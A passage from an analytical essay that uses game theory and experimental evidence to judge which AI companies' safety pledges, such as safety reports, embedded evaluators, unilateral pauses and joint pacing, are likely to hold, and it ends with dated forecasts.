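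This is evidence for enforceable agreements more than for cheap talk. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, as does the earlier model it builds on, *To regulate or not* (2019). If a catastrophe also destroyed careful companies, a reckless one would have less reason to hold back than the model assumes.

We cannot determine from these models how large *F* and *H* are for a real company. The stag hunt is a more plausible model for safety practices that slow a company only slightly, and for companies whose leaders really expect a disaster that would ruin them too. For a pause that could make a company lose its lead, the prisoner's dilemma is the safer assumption until the company gives something up to show otherwise.

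### Companies are not students

Psychologists and economists have run some direct tests of the third assumption by comparing groups with individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons in games with mixed motives and found that groups generally competed more than individuals. One explanation is that group members give one another reasons to be greedy and to distrust the other side.

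*Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* (Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, 2010) reports coordination-game experiments with 1,101 people, in which teams of three coordinated much more efficiently than individuals. Experiments on individuals may therefore overstate how much companies would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and understate how well they would coordinate in a stag hunt. A team of three students is still very different from a company with a board, shareholders and thousands of staff.

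*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) examined cooperation at high stakes on the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants talked and then secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot that averaged over $20,000. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. About half of the contestants chose to split, so large sums do not always prevent cooperation. However, the contestants were on television and would have to face their families afterwards, which may have discouraged stealing.

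In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) found that contestants who only implied that they would cooperate, or attached conditions, were less likely to cooperate than those who promised outright. They suggested that people who dislike lying but plan to steal choose words they can later defend as true. A company's lawyers have the same reason to prefer such words.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed 338 people who played an AI race game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

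People were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They were much more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. The last two results came from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. The players could not talk, and again the risk fell only on the person who took it. But if companies react in the same way, a company will be under the most pressure to break its pledge when it starts to fall behind.

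Companies also differ from students in that the person who made a promise may leave, and a new chief executive then inherits somebody else's promise. People in Vanberg's experiment were less likely to keep somebody else's promise than their own, though the later experiment in Rome found almost no difference.

Organisations have substitutes for a personal sense of obligation. They can write a promise into their procedures, require board approval to change it, and hire people whose job is to carry it out. Employees who joined because of a pledge may resign or speak out if the company drops it, and SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. So a pledge can outlast the person who made it, mostly because of the work done after it is announced.

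### When other audiences are listening

Some pledges clearly address rivals. Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. But most pledges also reach regulators, customers, investors and staff, who may respond differently.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that adding a second listener can make a speaker more or less honest. In the payoff table above, let *F* be 6 and *H* be 8, and suppose a company's promise would persuade its rival to be careful instead of racing. A company that plans to be careful gains 14, because it avoids both the harm and falling behind. A company that plans to race gains only 6. Since both gain, both make the promise, and the rival learns nothing from it.

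Now suppose investors also hear the promise, believe that it will hurt profits, and mark down the company's shares, which costs the company 10. The careful company still comes out 4 ahead by promising, but the racer would lose 4 and stays quiet, so investors can now tell from a promise that the company is careful. If regulators also hear the promise and drop a rule that would have cost the company 10, both kinds of company will promise again.

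A pledge is less informative to rivals when outsiders reward the company for making it. A company that announces a slowdown just as a legislature considers strict rules gives its rivals little information, because it might only be trying to avoid the rules. An announcement that annoys investors or drives away customers is more convincing. By this standard, the jump in Anthropic's share price on the day of Amodei's November essay made his promises a little less informative, though other news may have caused the jump.

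Critics go further and accuse the companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that all of his September proposals benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring everyone to run tests that Anthropic already runs. Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because governments require it and can fine them heavily. Without that backing, he argues, evaluators will either earn much less than the staff around them and apply for jobs at the company, or depend on the company's funders for their pay. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

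The usual answer is that a proposal can help a company and still be good policy. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked governments to make evaluators compulsory and that OpenAI has backed a bill in Congress that would do so. Some of Amodei's later proposals would also restrict Anthropic more than its own promises do. For example, the legally required wait he recommended before new models help with AI research is several times longer than Anthropic's voluntary one.

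That weakens the charge that the proposals are purely self-serving, but it doesn't answer Karpf's point about evaluators. The history of other industries supports him. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in the American nuclear power and chemical industries. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator could monitor it and impose real penalties.

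### What rivals may lawfully agree

Players in an experiment can legally say "I'll cooperate if you will," but two competitors who agree to limit what they offer customers may be forming a cartel. Students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment used unrestricted conversation to keep prices high, which is what competition law exists to prevent.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They say the companies' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) or to companies asking the government for rules (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and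 Google violated antitrust laws*).

Whatever the court decides, the threat of such suits changes how companies talk. A company that promises on its own to slow down takes little legal risk, but it has no assurance that its rivals will slow down too. A conditional promise that rivals accept would reassure everyone, but it carries more legal risk because it looks much more like an agreement. Lawyers will therefore push companies to make separate public announcements and avoid open-ended conversation with each other. In experiments where players could gain by cheating, however, conversation has usually worked better than announcements.

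A government could solve this by permitting the talks or running them. Amodei wrote in September that it would help if the US government mediated or "at least" enabled talks between companies. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law, but the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The administration's suspicion is reasonable, since an exemption broad enough to cover a slowdown might also cover an agreement to keep out new competitors. A narrower exemption could let the companies agree on safety tests and waiting periods but not on prices, customers or products.

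### Developers outside the agreement

All six companies that signed the White House Accord are American, and the other slowdown talks have also been mostly among American companies. Elon Musk has suggested that three or four leading Chinese companies should join in testing rivals' models, but Rubio-Licht expects their cooperation to be hard to get. Amodei's plan leaves agreements with authoritarian governments until last, and then only "to the extent this is possible" (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). The Chinese developer Z.ai did sign the Seoul commitments, though it did not publish its framework on time.

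An outsider that keeps racing could undo the others' restraint. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites this plan as an example that opponents of a moratorium use. If such an outsider is about to cause the harm anyway, the American companies are in the right-hand column of the payoff table, and each does better by racing.

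Roussel and colleagues model the same problem between two states. If both fear losing control of AI enough, each has reason to pause whatever the other does. If they fear it somewhat less, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Racing is most tempting when the two are almost level. A state that is ahead may pause while the one behind keeps going, hoping to overtake it.

The outsider matters less while it is well behind. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader can stop and wait until either safety research or its rival catches up. The leader can do this without a promise from the follower. American companies could similarly agree to slow down while their lead over China lasts. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement or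 some other way to keep Chinese developers from catching up.

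## Which AI pledges are likely to hold

The experiments cannot give exact odds that an AI company will keep its word, but they do show which features of a promise to look at. Most of them fall under six questions:

1. How much does a company lose if it alone complies? People cooperated far less in prisoner's dilemmas where cheating paid more.
2. Does it gain by promising and then not complying? Players in Manchester broke many more promises in the game where they could profit from lying.
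3. Has everyone who matters spoken? In some stag hunts, a second promise gave the first speaker the reassurance they lacked.
4. How many must comply? Partners who are each 90% reliable may be good enough for a pair but not for a group of four.
5. Does everyone know exactly what triggers the pledge? In Magdeburg, pledges collapsed when nobody knew where the threshold was.
6. Would others see a breach, and soon? Repeated dealings protect a promise only if cheating comes to light quickly.

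The first question matters most. If a company loses little by complying alone, it doesn't have to trust its rivals, so it hardly matters how many of them comply or what they have said. The main risk is that the company won't bother to comply and nobody will notice. If it loses a lot by complying alone, the pledge is likely to hold only if most of the other questions have good answers too.

A pledge holds if the company does what the original wording requires, on time, without first changing that wording. A company that openly withdraws a pledge has not kept it, even if it has good reasons.

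| Pledge | Loss from complying alone | Gain from a false promise | Has everyone who matters spoken? | How many must comply? | Precise trigger? | Would a breach be seen? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety frameworks and model reports | Small | Small | Not needed | One | Mostly | Yes, within weeks | Holds |
| Outside testing before release | Small to medium | Medium | Not needed | One | No | Partly | Holds in a weak form |
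| Embedded evaluators | Medium | Medium | Anthropic and OpenAI have | One | No | Yes, if evaluators can speak freely | Holds at Anthropic, uncertain elsewhere |
| The Accord's audits | Small | Medium | All six signatories have | One | Dates yes, content no | Appointments yes, findings no | Appointments hold, substance uncertain |
| Securing model weights | Medium, partly repaid | Small | Not needed | One | No | Rarely | Holds in part |
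| Unilateral pause at a capability threshold | Large | Medium | No | One | No | Mostly by insiders | Fails |
| Joint pacing by US companies | Large | Large | Praise, but no joint promise | About four | No | Only with evaluators | Fails |
| Pacing that includes Chinese developers | Large | Large | No | Six or more | No | Hardly | Fails |

"One" means a company's compliance does some good even if no other company complies. This is only partly true of securing weights, because a thief who wants a frontier model can target whichever company protects its weights least.

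The forecast for pledges to allow outside testing is cautious because much of the testing is hidden. In June, President Trump signed an order that lets the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The review process is confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Unless it is published, outsiders can't tell whether a company whose review was shorter than usual broke its word.

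The entry for embedded evaluators includes OpenAI because Altman said in September that it would match Anthropic's commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

### Publishing reports: a pledge that should hold

Writing a safety report takes staff time and may reveal something useful to rivals. But a company that publishes one still gets credit from customers and regulators even if its rivals don't publish, and it gains little by promising a report and then publishing nothing, because the missing report is obvious. It is also fairly clear when a report is due, although companies can argue about what counts as a release.

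Suppose publishing a report costs a company $2 million, and getting caught without one costs $5 million in fines, lost customers and embarrassment. If people are certain to notice a missing report, the company saves $3 million by publishing, whatever its rivals do, so its critical belief is zero.

With these numbers, publishing the report is worthwhile if the chance of getting caught skipping it is at least 40%. If the chance were 20%, a selfish company would skip the report and expect to lose only $1 million. A company could therefore keep the promise for a famous model but break it for one it uses only internally, where it is less likely to get caught.

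### Joint pacing: a pledge that should fail

Because the leading American companies are so close in capability, a joint slowdown probably needs at least Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX (xAI's owner). The four have not promised one another any particular limit.

AI companies also have not settled what to limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level, which requires an agreed way to measure capability. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has also presented employees with three pacing proposals discussed in the industry, and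 it expects OpenAI to find agreement difficult.

The size of the problem depends on numbers that nobody knows. These are assumptions, not estimates:

- All four companies must pace, and if any of them races, the harm is the same as if all did.
- Racing adds a 20% chance of a disaster that would destroy every company, so it costs each company 20% of its value on average.
- A company that paces while a rival races loses another 15% of its value.
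- A company that races while the other three pace gains 15%.

Let *p* be the chance that all three of the others pace. A company that paces loses 35% of its value if any of them races, or 35(1 − *p*) on average. A company that races loses 20 − 15*p* on average. Pacing is therefore the better choice only if

35(1 − *p*) ≤ 20 − 15*p*

which simplifies to *p* ≥ 0.75. If the other three act independently, the company must be about 91% sure of each one. If it is only 80% sure of each, there is a 51% chance that all three will pace. Pacing then costs it about 17% of its value on average, and racing about 12%.

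A company that thinks racing adds only a 10% chance of disaster would race even if it trusted the others to pace, because it would gain 15% by being first and lose only 10% on average from the added risk. A company that intends to race also gains 15% if its promise persuades the other three to pace, so promises alone will not give them the confidence they need.

### Changing the design of a pledge

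The same assumptions give a rough idea of which change to a joint pacing pledge would help most.

| Change | Confidence needed in each other company |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| A precise trigger | 91% |
| A condition on rivals' conduct, with breaches discovered late | 91% |
| Two necessary parties instead of four | 75% |
| A condition on rivals' conduct, with fast outside verification | 63% |

The last row assumes that evaluators report a breach quickly and that the pledge then lets everyone else speed up again. It also assumes this cuts both the cheat's gain and the others' loss from 15% to 5%, which lowers the critical belief from 75% to 25%.

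A pledge to slow AI development needs both verification and a condition that lets companies speed up again if a rival cheats. If the pledge is unconditional, an honest company still falls behind after evaluators expose a cheat. If companies can't check on one another, they discover cheating too late or end the agreement over a false rumour.

A precise trigger can instead make companies more reliable, without lowering the confidence each needs. Suppose each rival is 95% likely to want to comply, but a vague trigger leaves a 20% chance that it will decide the trigger has not been reached. The rival is then only 76% likely to comply. A precise trigger would bring this back to 95%, above the 91% threshold. But if the main worry is that rivals will cheat deliberately, a precise trigger does little unless someone can check whether they comply.

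Limiting an agreement to fewer parties helps only if it can work without the others. While four companies are within months of one another in AI development, leaving two out would let those two race.

For other pledges, a different change may matter most:

- For the Accord's audits, it is outside access to the findings, because a company can appoint an auditor and then ignore what the auditor says.
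- For testing before release, it is a precise rule on how long testers get and which version of the model they see.
- For model weights, it is an outside inspection that confirms a company met a stated standard without revealing how.
- For pacing that includes Chinese developers, it is having fewer necessary parties, which is possible only while the American lead lasts.

None of these changes would make a pledge to pause unilaterally for a long time likely to hold. A precise trigger would make a breach more obvious, but it would also give the company a reason to rewrite the trigger before reaching it. Making the pause conditional on rivals pausing too would turn it into a joint promise. A shorter pause would help more, because the company would lose less by pausing alone. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's six-week delay, though they might react very differently to a year-long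 one.

### Promises with conditions

Anthropic's June offer to stop if rivals stopped "under the same conditions" was a conditional promise. Reischmann and Oechssler studied a formal version for repeated public goods games in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (2018). In their mechanism, each member states *k*, the smallest total number of contributors at which they are willing to contribute.

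Suppose a group has four members, and each contribution takes 10 points from the giver and gives 4 to every member, including the giver. A lone contributor loses 6 points, and two contributors lose 2 each. Three contributors gain 2 points each, and four gain 6 each. A member who says "I will contribute if at least three of us do" therefore cannot lose by making the offer. The organiser collects contributions from the largest group whose conditions are all met.

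If all four members say this, all four contribute. But a member who refuses can collect 12 points while the other three contribute. If those three instead contribute only when all four do (*k* = 4), the fourth gets nothing by refusing and 6 points by joining. A stricter condition removes the temptation to free ride, but then one stubborn member can keep everyone from contributing.

Reischmann and Oechssler proved that if members use only risk-free messages like these and keep switching to ones that serve them better, every stable outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Efficiency does not guarantee that everyone contributes, since an outcome with three contributors and one free rider can also be efficient.

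Two laboratory experiments, one in that paper and one in Reischmann's *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2015), used mechanisms of this kind, in which the rules carry out a promise once its condition is met. AI companies have no organiser to carry out their promises. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each said "I will slow down if three of us do", each would still have to decide whether the other two had slowed down, and could then secretly continue without slowing down.

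A September letter, available from the New York State Assembly (2026), comes closer to supplying an organiser. It calls on frontier companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties can verify. Negotiators would choose the condition, and the third parties would report whether each company had met it. The third parties could not force anyone to slow down, but a company that was only afraid of slowing down alone would have much less to fear. The companies would still need permission under competition law to negotiate.

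### How the questions do on past pledges

The outcomes of seven earlier pledges are known at least roughly.

| Past pledge | What the six questions suggest | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Help people recognize AI-generated images and audio | Holds | Mostly kept by companies that make them |
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Holds | Mostly kept, but xAI's final version was late and Z.ai still had none more than a year later |
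| Publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Holds | About three weeks late, though Google denied breaking its word |
| Reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities | Holds | Half of the companies showed no evidence of doing so |
| Give OpenAI's safety team 20% of its secured computing power | Fails | Insiders said the team got far less |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic, 2023) | Fails | Anthropic dropped the general promise in 2026 |
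| Admit embedded evaluators (Anthropic, 2026) | Uncertain | Started within about five weeks |

The questions predict best for promises that would have been very burdensome to keep. They wrongly predict that companies would keep their promise to reward people for reporting vulnerabilities, which was affordable and easy to check. Companies may have broken it because it had no deadline and few people were waiting for them to act. Even a visible breach does a company little harm if nobody with power over the company is looking. The same explanation could apply to Z.ai's missing framework.

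They also miss restraint that no pledge required. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has held back releases because its systems for detecting misuse were not good enough. In both cases the danger was close and the company stood to suffer, so stopping briefly may have been in its own interest. A pledge made years in advance to pause over a danger that falls mostly on other people is harder to keep.

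This check is weak evidence for the questions, because whoever applied them already knew all seven outcomes. It is easy to call a promise "costly" after a company has broken it. Some of the cases are also famous only because they went wrong.

The first question alone would have sorted the seven cases as well as all six did. Support for the other five questions comes from laboratory experiments, and we can test whether they improve forecasts about companies only on pledges whose outcomes are not yet known.

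### What would prove the predictions wrong

The confidence levels below are judgements, not results of the calculations above. Each date is a convenient time to check, unless the row gives an official deadline. "The three leading companies" are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Pledge | Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and model reports | The three leading companies keep publishing them | 85% | By 30 June 2027, one of them has had a new flagship model on general release for 30 days without a safety report |
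| Outside testing before release | The three leading companies keep doing some | 75% | By 30 June 2027, one of them releases a flagship model and its safety report describes no outside testing before release |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR keeps its access | 90% | METR or Anthropic announces before 30 June 2027 that the access has ended |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI admits some with similar access | 60% | OpenAI has not named any by 30 June 2027 |
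| The Accord's auditors | All six companies appoint one by the 31 December 2026 deadline | 80% | By 31 January 2027, one of the six has not confirmed that it met the deadline |
| The Accord's audit findings | Most companies keep them private | 85% | Four or more publish their auditor's main findings by 31 December 2027 |
| Securing model weights | No known theft of unreleased weights from the six companies | 70% | One of them, or a government, confirms a theft by 31 December 2027 |
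| Unilateral pause | None of the three leading companies stops frontier training for long while its rivals continue | 85% | One of them does so for more than three months by 31 December 2027 |
| Joint pacing by US companies | No verified joint limit lasts | 85% | By 31 December 2027, the four companies have kept a common limit for six months, and outside evaluators confirm it |
| Pacing that includes Chinese developers | No verified limit covers them | 95% | By 31 December 2027, a leading Chinese developer has kept such a limit for six months, and outside evaluators confirm it |

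Some of these tests are much weaker than others. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence of security, since a skilled thief might leave no trace. The forecasts that no slowdown will last are also easy to get right, because companies may never agree to slow down at all. The stronger tests are whether all six companies appoint auditors on time and whether OpenAI matches Anthropic on evaluators.

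An earlier test comes in January, when Anthropic's six-week delay is due to end. A company can manage a small, short act of restraint alone, so Anthropic will probably keep to this one (90% confidence). A credible report that it began pretraining its next model before 1 January would count against this prediction. If the delay runs into March while rivals keep training, the forecast for unilateral pauses will be wrong. The 14-day wait is a poorer test because Anthropic could end the experiment without clearly breaking a promise.

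Governments could also change the rules companies face before the companies have time to keep or break their pledges. The White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan). That period ends on about 12 February 2027. If the government allowed companies to negotiate a slowdown, that would be a good reason to lower the 85% forecast against joint pacing, especially if the permission came with outside checks.

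Johnson reports that the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives has called AI regulation a top priority for his party's new majority. If Congress required evaluators or waiting periods, companies might comply to avoid penalties, and their compliance would no longer test whether a voluntary pledge can hold.

China's position could change too, though probably in smaller steps. Amodei notes that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A country gives up far less by warning a rival about an accident than by slowing down, so the hotline could succeed without making a joint slowdown much more likely.
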